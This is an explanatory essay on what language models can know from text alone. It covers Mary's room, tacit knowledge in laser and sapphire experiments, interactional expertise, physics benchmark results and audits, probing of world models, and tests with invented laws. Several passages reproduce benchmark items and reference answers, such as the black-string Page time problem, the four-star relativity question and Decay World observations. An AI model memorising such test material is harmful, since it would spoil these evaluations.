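Daniel Dennett denied that Mary learns anything, arguing that people underestimate how much someone with complete physical knowledge could work out. If her captors tried to trick her with a blue banana, she could scan her own brain, see that its activity matched that of people looking at blue, and avoid the trap. In this story, Mary uses a measurement to identify the colour she is seeing. Dennett and his critics disagree about whether she could also learn from it what blue looks like. His argument also depends on Mary's complete physical knowledge, and no language model has anything close to that.

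Jackson gave up his own argument in the late 1990s. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he reasoned that seeing red affects a person physically and leaves a memory trace, which sustains their knowledge of what red is like. Since this knowledge has purely physical causes, there is no good reason to think that it reveals anything beyond the physical. He came to agree with Lewis and Nemirow about what Mary gains. He also concluded that someone with a false memory trace of seeing red would know what it is like without ever having seen it. This weakens the claim that only experience can teach such knowledge, because the knowledge depends on the state that the experience leaves behind. However, reading about red does not normally produce that state in a person.

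All of these replies except Dennett's accept that Mary's books could not have given her what she gains by looking. They also leave her able to answer most questions people would ask her about colour, such as whether two paints will match under a street lamp or which tomatoes shoppers will call red. Knut Nordby, a real specialist in colour vision, saw no colours.

An example from Martine Nida-Rümelin shows that experience without information also leaves a person's knowledge incomplete. Marianna leaves a black-and-white room for one with coloured furniture and abstract paintings but no pictures of the sky. She now knows what it is like to see blue and red, but may wrongly guess that the sky looks to other people the way a red chair looks to her. A language model is in the reverse position, because it can correctly report that the sky looks blue to people without having experienced blue.

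### Skill that the papers left out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. One of his examples, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side stays up by steering into a curve on that side. If the bicycle leans at an angle θ and moves at speed v, the radius of the curve that balances it is roughly

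r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a lean of 2 degrees, the radius is about 73 metres at 5 metres per second and about 18 metres at half that speed. Cyclists make this adjustment constantly. Hardly any of them know the formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

A language model can derive the formula for balancing a bicycle from Newton's laws, but that does not enable it to ride one. However, engineers have built robot bicycles that balance by explicit rules, so knowledge that is tacit in people can be explicit in a machine. Besides the rules, the robot needs a sensor for its lean and a motor for its handlebars.

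Tacit knowledge also affects whether one laboratory can repeat another's work. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with access to internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff.

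Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that the authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow them could not overcome the difficulties. Yet two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

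Collins did not claim that written instructions could never be enough. His sample was small, and scientists had written the early papers mainly to establish that they were first. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but when an American laboratory set out to follow it, its members began by telephoning the authors.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) identified more exactly what visitors learn. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an extraordinarily long time, as measured by the quality factor, Q. If a crystal vibrates at frequency f, the size of its vibration shrinks over time t in proportion to e^(−πft/Q). At 40,000 vibrations per second, typical of these samples, a crystal with a Q of 100 million takes about 13 minutes to fall to 37% of its starting vibration. With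 a Q of 20 million, it takes less than three. The Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million, but until 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. A group in Glasgow passed 100 million that June, after a visit to Moscow and two visits from a Russian physicist.

The Glasgow physicists had hung their crystals from steel piano wire. Their visitor used fine Chinese silk, which he greased with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose. He also made tiny adjustments for days before accepting a low result. A book by the Russian group mentioned pork fat, but no vocabulary existed for exactly how much to use or how much patience the work required.

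Collins gave several reasons why such knowledge goes unwritten. Scientists may keep a trick to themselves, or a journal may have no room for it. The expert and the learner may focus on different details, so neither thinks to mention the one that matters. Some things are much easier to show than to describe, and experts do others without realising their importance. He also listed abilities that may be impossible in principle to put into words, such as speaking one's native language acceptably, but he saw no sign that these had delayed the sapphire work.

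Most of what the Glasgow group lacked had not been written down but could have been, and Collins has since published some of it. A language model trained on his account could suggest silk and lard to another laboratory, but it could not pass on a detail that no one had recorded. Finding such details takes repeated trials with the apparatus, but not always an expert visitor. Collins mentions an Australian group that independently reproduced the Russian result with tungsten wire.

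### Judgement learned from talk

People may be able to learn good judgement from language even where they cannot learn a skill that way. From the mid-1990s, Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes and other violent events produce. He was not a physicist, but by the end of the decade he was joining their technical arguments. In 2000 he challenged Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, over whether work on a 40-metre prototype had taught the physicists enough about noise to justify building detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins had taken his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he could follow Barish's replies and argue back.

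Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability *interactional expertise*. They argue that conversation cannot teach someone to practise physics, but can teach them to understand the practice well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. The strongest form of their hypothesis is that no test using language alone could distinguish someone fully immersed in experts' talk from an expert who also does the work.

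In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepted that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, but argued that an individual can learn the language without having that kind of body. Lions would not talk about chairs as people do, because their knees bend differently. But a lion cub that could converse and grew up among people could learn to talk about chairs as they do.

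Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with an imitation game, a relative of Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's group and one who pretends to. In one version, the judge and one participant had normal colour vision and the pretender was colour-blind. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that judges could not tell the two apart by how they talked about colour. The researchers also asked people without perfect pitch to pretend to have it, and judges who had it usually caught them. This is probably because colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while few people spend much time listening to musicians discuss perfect pitch.

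Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes the version in which Collins himself posed as a physicist. An expert set seven questions about gravitational-wave physics, and Collins and a physicist in the field each answered them. Nine other researchers in the field then compared the two sets of answers. Seven could not decide which came from the physicist, and two chose Collins. The result is impressive for a sociologist, but nine judges and seven questions are too few to show that his judgement equalled a physicist's across the field.

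In 2007 Collins and Evans began testing blind people to find the point at which their hypothesis failed. They had not really believed the hypothesis, and were surprised not to find that point. They have since accepted that the hypothesis needs modifying for some conditions that affect early brain development. They also note that it is hard to show that participants learned only from language. Most colour-blind people see some colours, for example, and blind people know a great deal about space and shape through touch.

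The experiments can show only a limited amount about language models, because each participant lacked one sense or one profession and had the rest of human life to draw on, while a model trained on text lacks all of it. Collins and Evans also use "language" to mean taking part in a community's conversations, which is broader than written words, and the laser study suggests that people pass on much in conversation that they never write down. Collins and Evans suspect that interactional expertise decays without regular contact with practitioners. A model has a similar problem once its training ends, and a search tool can only partly solve it.

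In 1996 Collins argued that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised, or brought up in a community. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024), he acknowledges that language models have become startlingly better at handling language but maintains that learning from the internet is not socialisation. He connects this lack of socialisation with the way models produce fabrications as fluently as facts. He allows that future systems might acquire something equivalent if they come to understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

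The imitation game is a weak test of a language model's judgement. A model trained to predict text could talk fluently about detector noise and still judge the noise badly. A better test would be to have the model predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet.

### When the claim is about the experience

Some claims are about an experience, for example that a drill hurts, that a wine tastes sour or that a chair is comfortable. On these claims, the report of the person having the experience has special authority. Lewis explained why in the case of pain. Having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a pain cannot be milder than it feels, in the way that tea can be cooler than it feels.

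Having an experience gives a person authority only about how it feels. A patient with toothache is the best judge of how much it hurts, but may point to the wrong tooth, and an X-ray can reveal the mistake.

Reports of feelings can be wrong too, and Nagel denied that people are infallible about their own experience. Someone who expects a hot iron and is touched with ice may cry out that it burns, then realise that it was only cold. Memory is a larger source of error. In the 1990s Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, and to rate the whole procedure afterwards. The later ratings depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure had taken. A report of pain made at the time is therefore better evidence than one made a week later.

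A model can learn how people generally respond to an experience without having it, provided that someone has asked them, and it can sometimes predict their responses in new cases. Textile researchers found from wearers' reports that wool prickles when it contains too many fibres thicker than about 30 micrometres, because thick fibres press on the skin instead of bending. A model can use that result and a microscope measurement of a new cloth to predict whether it will prickle. The smell of a chemical with an unfamiliar structure is harder to predict because reports on other chemicals may be a poor guide, so someone will have to smell it.

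Averaging many reports removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If a tasting method leads all participants to choose hotter coffee than they would normally drink, a larger sample will not correct that bias.

An average also gives little information about any one person. Suppose people's preferred coffee temperatures have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 4 degrees. The average from 87 people, the number in the German study of coffee temperatures, would then typically be off by only 4/√87, or about 0.4 degrees. A model that learned this average could estimate coffee drinkers' average preference more accurately than a drinker who knew only their own taste. But if it used the average to predict the next customer's preference, it would still typically be off by about 4 degrees.

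The model could do better by asking the customer, even if people describe their own preferences imperfectly. Suppose customers' answers are typically off by 2 degrees and the average by 4. If both errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate weights each source by one over its squared error. That is 1/4 for the customer's answer and 1/16 for the average, so the answer gets 80% of the weight. If the average is 63 °C and the customer asks for 68 °C, the best estimate of what they will enjoy is 67 °C.

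## Tests on physics problems with a definite answer

In 2022 Shanahan doubted that anyone could trust a language model's multi-step arguments. Physics problems with a definite answer can test this because the theory is established, the question states the conditions, and a mistake in the reasoning usually produces a wrong number.

### Fifty unpublished problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Each answer had to be easy to verify, hard to guess and unpublished. Contributors mostly achieved this by altering a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. Without AI, a leading expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably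 longer.

Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result, and none is a famous open question. The team kept problems that AI could already solve, so the scores reflect ordinary work of this kind rather than problems chosen to defeat the models.

They tested five agents, each a language model with software that let it write and run code. The agents could also search the web on one of the two tracks. Each agent attempted each problem once per track. The questions supplied values for the physical quantities, including some irrelevant ones, and asked for numbers instead of formulas, which are awkward to grade because the same expression can take many equivalent forms.

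| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.33 per problem.

Each agent had only one run per track, so differences of a few problems mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 failed four problems on each track, but only two of them were the same. GLM-5.3 did worse with web access largely because it made a sign error early in a chain of four linked problems and got all four wrong. The gap between the best and worst agents is far too large to explain by chance differences between runs.

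Removing web search had little effect, which shows how much physics the models had memorised. One problem gives the catalogue number of a paper on black holes and uses the paper's notation without explaining it. A person could not start without looking the paper up, yet GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both solved it offline. They must have recalled the formulas they needed from training, so their derivations started from accurately remembered testimony.

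Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had corrected the errors, the agent's answers were right in every case. Redoing the calculations settled the disagreements without an experiment. However, this method would miss any mistake that the agent and the expert had both made.

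### One problem step by step

One of the 50 problems asks for the Page time of a black string with two branes. A black string is a black hole stretched along an extra dimension of space, and the branes are surfaces where that space ends. The problem concerns entropy, which here measures how strongly the black string is linked with the radiation around it. In this branch of theory, physicists can calculate the entropy from the area of the smallest candidate surface.

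Two kinds of surface compete. One stretches from the place where the branes meet, called the defect, to a brane, and its area stays the same. The other starts at the defect, passes through the black string's horizon and reaches the matching defect on the far side. Its area grows with time. The smaller area gives the entropy, so the entropy rises until the growing surface is as large as the constant one, then levels off. The Page time is the moment at which this happens:

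A_horizon(t_Page) = A_brane

To solve the problem, an agent must combine recall, adaptation and computation:

1. **Recall.** The agent has to understand the terms, which the prompt does not explain, and find or remember a 2020 paper that solved a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. **Adaptation.** The new problem has four dimensions, so the agent must change the paper's equations to match. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 failed here by using formulas that hold only in five dimensions. Without it, they and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash calculated the lengths of curves when the problem called for the areas of surfaces.
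3. **Computation.** The new equations have no solution that anyone can write as a formula, and they break down at the end points. The agent needs an approximate solution near those points and a numerical method, called shooting, for the rest. It guesses a starting value, follows the equations across, checks how far the result misses the condition at the other end, and adjusts the guess. Once it has both areas, it can find the time at which they are equal.

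A co-author of the 2020 paper took about a day to adapt his own calculation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem on both tracks.

### The curve that no agent could explain

The only problem that defeated every agent ran in the opposite direction. It showed a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it, with at most five terms, no derivative above the first and round-number coefficients between −1000 and 1000. The contributor had drawn the curve from this equation:

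f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

f(t − 1) is the value of the function one unit of time earlier. D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which extend the idea of a rate of change to orders between 0 and 1 and depend on the function's past as well as its present. Few people asked for a "differential equation" would think of using a delay or fractional derivatives, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the question may seem unfair. But they would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well by eye. In a separate conversation, GPT-6 Astra guessed that the equation needed both fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not search thoroughly enough to find the coefficients.

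A curve can be derived from an equation, but finding an equation from a curve is more like inferring the law of gravity from pictures of a falling apple, because several equations can fit. Chandra and colleagues note that their solution is not the only one. Tests with invented laws of physics examine a model's ability to infer equations better than a single trick question, which is weak evidence.

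### When the answer key is wrong

Other physics benchmarks had suggested that models were much weaker. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Yale University, investigated why. They had physicists audit six benchmarks, focusing on cases that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had apparently got wrong.

They counted a case as a model error only if the question was well posed, the reference answer was right and the model's answer was wrong. If the question was well posed and both answers were right, they counted it as a grader error. If the question or the reference answer was defective, they counted it as a benchmark error, regardless of the model's answer.

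Some of the grading failures were elementary. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but the automatic grader compared how the expressions were written and gave the model no marks. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector, without giving its speed or the distance. The reference answer was 33 nanoseconds. The model replied that nobody could determine the time from the information given, and the reviewer agreed.

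On four of the benchmarks, the auditors reviewed all 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in runs covering 502 questions. They attributed 143 failures to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model. They then tested the model again after removing or repairing defective questions and replacing the graders:

| Benchmark | Original questions | Original score | Questions kept | Corrected score |
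|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 82 | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 74 | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |

The rise on HLE-Physics needs caution, because the auditors looked only at questions the model had failed and removed 86 of them. If the model had scored nothing on those 86, removing them would alone have raised its score from 47% to about 82%. What the improvement means therefore depends on whether the 86 questions really were defective. PhD students reviewed these four benchmarks and could see a preliminary review written by AI. When two of them labelled the same question, they agreed 71% of the time, and a third review settled the rest. However, Ansari and colleagues report that the model often solved a question correctly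 when the reference answer was wrong, so the removed questions were not simply ones it could not do.

### Why the CritPt score changed so much

More than 50 physicists wrote CritPt, a set of research-scale challenges. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that experts spent more than 40 hours on average reviewing each challenge. Even so, Ansari and colleagues found defects in 21 of the 56 challenges they examined. One of the defective challenges was to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it did not specify which of two common conventions to use for the spins. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

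The scores of 32.3% and 87.5% cover different sets of questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis calculated the lower score as an average over five attempts at 70 challenges. The auditors had the expertise to review only 56 of these. They repaired 19 and excluded two that they could not repair. The higher score is an average over four attempts at the remaining 54.

The change of questions cannot explain most of the gap. Before the auditors repaired anything, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges. Even if it had failed the other 14 every time, it would have scored 66% on all 70, about twice the published figure.

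Most of the difference must therefore come from how the two groups ran and graded the test. According to *CritPt Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis ran the challenges without agent software and sent the answers to the benchmark authors' grading server. The auditors gave the model tools, including code execution, and had to derive their own reference answers because the official ones are secret. Ansari and colleagues suspect grading errors like those on the other benchmarks, but they could not see which answers the server had rejected because it reports only total scores. Their data do not show how much of the gain came from tools and how much from grading.

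A separate correction gave a similar result. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements and measured 88.4% for its model Claude Fable 5.1. On the original version, the best result Artificial Analysis lists is 35.7%, for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. That figure clearly understates what models can do on such problems. The benchmark's developers have since released a revised version, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes 40 of its harder challenges in the company's overall index of model ability.

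The audit also found real mistakes, many of them made after mostly correct work. In one particle physics question, all four attempts found the right three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. In another, all four used the motion of the centre of mass to work out where the pieces of an exploding projectile would land. That method relates the pieces' positions at a single moment, but the pieces can hit the ground at different times.

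The model also accepted a claim that a certain material is always superconducting. Checking the extreme case in which the material's electrons cannot move between sites, which the question allowed, would have exposed the error.

### Checking an answer without an experiment

Considering an extreme case is one of several ways to check a derivation from the inside. A question about a diver, which an automatic grader in the audit wrongly marked as failed, shows how these checks work. The diver falls 10 metres from rest and enters the water at speed V0. Under water, the only force slowing the diver is a drag of bv², where v is the speed and b is a constant. If the diver's mass is m, the model's answer for the depth after t seconds in the water was:

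x = (m/b) ln(1 + bV0t/m)

The formula has the right units. In this problem b/m is 0.4 per metre, so m/b is a length, and bV0t/m is a pure number, as it must be inside a logarithm. The formula also works just after entry, when drag has had little time to act and the depth should be close to V0t. At 14 metres per second, V0t is 14.0 cm after a hundredth of a second, and the formula gives 13.6 cm. An answer with an extra factor of 2 in front would have the right units but fail this second test. Conservation of energy confirms the entry speed, since a fall of 10 metres gives √(2 × 9.8 × 10), or 14 metres per second.

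A check of this kind can also expose an error by a human expert. One question in HLE-Physics concerns four stars, with θ12 as the angle that an observer sees between stars 1 and 2, and so on. One observer sees equal angles between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° and star 3 at 135° to both. The question asks what value the second observer would find for:

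(1 − cos θ14) / (1 − cos θ34)

The reference answer, −√2, is impossible. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction can be negative.

Symmetry gives the correct value. In special relativity, moving observers disagree about the angles between stars but agree on this combination of them:

R = (1 − cos θ14)(1 − cos θ23) / [(1 − cos θ12)(1 − cos θ34)]

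For the first observer all the angles are equal, so R is 1, and it must also be 1 for the second. For the second observer, 1 − cos θ12 is 1 and 1 − cos θ23 is 1 + √2/2, or about 1.707. The fraction in the question multiplied by 1.707 must therefore equal 1, so the fraction is exactly 2 − √2, or about 0.586. GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer.

Solving numerically for the position of star 4 puts it 76.9° from star 1 and 108.7° from star 3, and these angles again give 0.586.

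Numerical solutions need checks of their own. In one of the problems collected by Chandra and colleagues, the agent must write a program that calculates the structure of boron and magnesium atoms. It must first try the program on a one-electron atom, whose energy levels have an exact formula, and must also repeat the calculation on finer and finer grids. According to the prompt, some natural ways of setting up the equations give badly wrong energies that do not improve, or even get worse, as the grid becomes finer.

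Formal proof is the strictest check, because proof-checking software verifies every line, but a proof about the wrong equation can still pass.

### An answer can follow from a theory that is false

An agent can pass the check in the boron problem with an energy that is wrong for a real boron atom. The prompt requires the total energy to agree with a published reference value to within 0.0001 hartree, the unit of energy used for atoms. That reference value was itself calculated with the same approximate theory of how electrons interact. It implies that removing all five of boron's electrons takes about 24.34 hartree, but the measured energies for removing them one by one add up to about 24.66. The difference is about 3,000 times the permitted error. Comparing this approximation with a better theory takes only calculation, but measured energies are needed to show which is closer to the real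 atom.

The black-string Page time is even further from observation. Nobody could test it by looking at the sky, because it belongs to a universe with a negative cosmological constant, and astronomers' measurements of our own universe's expansion point to a positive one. Physicists study such models because the mathematics is manageable and may teach them something about real black holes.

A formal proof can show where a theory stops being realistic. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of recent mathematics by AI. The problem concerns the standard equations for the flow of fluids such as water. The proof, which includes a formal version, shows that a smooth flow obeying these equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water cannot do this. It consists of molecules, but the equations treat it as continuous,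 so they stop being accurate before the speed becomes infinite.

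## Tests with unfamiliar laws and everyday situations

Ansari and colleagues found that current models answer standard, clearly stated physics questions almost perfectly. But the laws behind those questions are all in the training text, so a high score does not show whether a model could answer without having read them. Some researchers have therefore trained networks on raw data to see whether the networks find a law themselves, and others have given models invented worlds in which the familiar laws are false. Everyday questions come without a formula. When a person asks how to get a car washed, the model has to notice which physical fact matters.

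### A network that predicted orbits but did not find gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict the planets' paths also learns the force that shapes them, as Newton explained Kepler's elliptical orbits by gravity. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded each as a long list of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

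Accurate paths cannot show which idea the network relies on, because ellipses and forces give the same paths. Vafa and colleagues therefore examined how it learned a new task. They trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, then had it predict the force everywhere else. Any learner has to fill such gaps using what it already assumes. If the network had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for its predictions to follow

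F = Gm1m2/r²

where m1 and m2 are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is the gravitational constant.

The predicted forces were inaccurate, even for our own solar system. To find out what law they followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which software searches for a formula that fits the data. Five samples of simulated solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m1)), which does not include distance. A comparison learner given the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law, so the method can detect the law when a learner's predictions follow it.

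This is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem, because the network was small, with 109 million adjustable weights, and was trained only on coordinates. A commercial language model is trained on text that states Newton's law, so it does not have to derive the law from data. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa said the team was asking whether such systems had yet made the step from prediction to explanation, not whether they could.

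The coordinates also held little information about the force. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, because gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet but the planet is also harder to move. The network could not have worked out the planet's mass, m2, from an orbit, although it could have learned how the force weakens with distance.

Rounding was another obstacle. Vafa and colleagues divided a range of 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 steps of 0.0143 AU. As with the falling apple, the effect of the force appears in x3 − 2x2 + x1, calculated from three successive positions. For the Earth at weekly intervals, this is at most 0.0145 AU, or about one step. For Jupiter it is less than a twentieth of a step. A learner that compared neighbouring positions would therefore miss the force because of rounding, but an ellipse fitted to a long stretch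 of the path would still predict well.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that a few changes to the training make a large difference. They found that the original network started out treating neighbouring steps as unrelated symbols and formed only an imprecise internal map of where the steps lay. They gave their own network exact coordinates and added noise during training, so it learned to tolerate small errors. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, when it was given a long record of past positions, but developed an internal representation of Newton's force when the record was short.

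A general-purpose network can therefore find the force, but Liu and colleagues gave it a substantial hint. They knew that the last two positions determine the next in Newton's mechanics, so they limited how much of the past the network could use. A scientist studying unknown physics would have to guess how much of the past to include.

### Boards and maps inside networks

Other experiments have found more structure inside networks. Othello is a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In 2023 a group led by Kenneth Li trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a small separate program that reads a network's internal activity, and it usually identified correctly what was on each square. When the group altered the activity to represent a different board,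 the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. The network was therefore using an internal representation of the board, which is a simple example of a world model.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta had trained on ordinary text. When the models processed the name of a place or historical figure, a simple probe could use their internal activity to estimate the place's latitude and longitude or when the person had lived. Nobody had given the models a map, so they must have built up this arrangement from what people had written. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

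Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello and reached a less favourable result. They trained several types of network on 20 million games, and each network's top-ranked move was then legal about 90% of the time. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task. The transformer scored 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, but an identical transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71. A network trained to draw the board often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

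The two sets of results are compatible. A network can represent enough of the board to choose a legal move without organising everything it later learns around that representation. Likewise, a language model may encode an accurate map of France and still fail to use it in an unfamiliar task.

Training on a particular environment can make a model's predictions about it very accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used simulated households that exist only as text. The model reads what an agent has done, such as opening a drawer, and predicts the simulator's next description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the description exactly in 65% of cases with no examples and in 77% with three. A much smaller model, trained on about 40,000 recorded episodes, reached 99.9%. Some of the larger models' errors were probably differences of wording, since GPT-5 rose from 35% to 67% after seeing three examples.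 In a simulated online shop, which was less predictable than the household, the small model reached only 79%. A real kitchen, unlike the simulated household, has no fixed list of descriptions to learn.

### Worlds with invented laws

A language model that already knows Newton's laws needs a different test. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described worlds with other laws to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each attempt had four stages:

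1. **Induction.** The model reads 10 to 12 everyday observations and proposes rules that explain them. It must not use terms such as "acceleration" or "energy".
2. **Formulation.** It rewrites the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply them.
3. **Prediction.** It uses the rules to predict what will happen in new situations.
4. **Review.** It looks for mistakes in its earlier answers.

Each stage took place in a new session, in which the model saw only its own earlier answers and not the reasoning behind them.

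In the simplest world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so F = mv. The prompt omits this law but includes four observations: a block under a steady pull moves at a steady speed, it stops the instant the pull ends, twice the pull gives twice the speed, and a block twice as heavy moves at half the speed. The speed must therefore be v = F/m.

One of the prediction questions concerns a race. Two blocks, one twice as heavy as the other, cover the same distance d under the same pull. In this world the time is

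t = d/v = md/F

so the heavier block takes twice as long. Under Newton's law each block would accelerate at F/m, and the time would be √(2md/F). The heavier block would then take only √2, or about 1.41, times as long. The answer reveals which law the model used. In the 45 numerical predictions for this world, no model got the direction of a change right but calculated its size with Newton's law.

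The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster, smoke rises of its own accord and a cart stops when nobody is pushing it. In the third, Decay World, everything measurable shrinks by 1% per second. Each model made five attempts at each world, and the table shows how many it passed:

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
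| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

To pass, an attempt had to succeed at induction, formulation and every prediction, and in the first two worlds it also needed a well-organised set of rules. GPT-5.5 found the right rules for F = mv and predicted correctly in all five attempts, but failed three of them because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Without the organisation requirement, 9 of the 15 attempts at F = mv would have passed. In the Aristotelian world, one Claude attempt lost marks partly for calling objects "denser" and for mentioning the modern answer about a falling feather to set it aside. Other failures were clearly physics errors. In four of its five attempts at F = mv, Gemini fell back on Newton's law at the first stage, despite the observations.

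In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. They never got the direction of a change wrong, but they got its size wrong in 23 cases. Zhang found that the most common mistake was to assume that energy was the quantity that decays. In one of the observations, a weight on a spring starts with a swing of 10 cm, and after 100 seconds the swing is 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 cm. The assumption doesn't fit this observation, because a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing. If the energy lost 1% per second, the swing would lose only about half a percent per second and would still be about 6 cm.

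But some of the 23 errors may come from a flaw in Decay World's rule. When a pendulum's angle of swing shrinks by 1%, the height its weight reaches shrinks by about 2%, because of the geometry of a circle. Both quantities are measurable, but they cannot both shrink by 1% per second, so a solver has to guess which one the rule applies to.

The models usually missed their own mistakes. When an attempt contained an error in the first three stages, they reported no error in 5 of 6 cases for F = mv, 7 of 9 for Aristotle and 10 of 15 for Decay World. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models. The pass rates describe the models of mid-2026, and all three models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the rates may be too low for the newest models.

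Zhang gave the models all the observations in advance. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) instead had agents investigate 22 simulated worlds with altered laws, such as gravity that weakens with distance at an unusual rate. The best of the eleven models passed only half. The models consistently failed when something hidden was at work, such as invisible matter pulling on the visible particles. Le Verrier faced a similar problem when he inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

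Models also have difficulty working out what would follow from an imagined change to the ordinary world. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on open-ended questions of this kind. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were still far from perfect, and all six did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others.

### Whether to walk to the car wash

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

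In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model ten times whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Five models correctly chose driving every time, and 33 never did. Models that chose walking typically said that the distance was short and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the person might need to drive the car into the car wash, but still recommended walking. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two options, only 71.5% chose driving.

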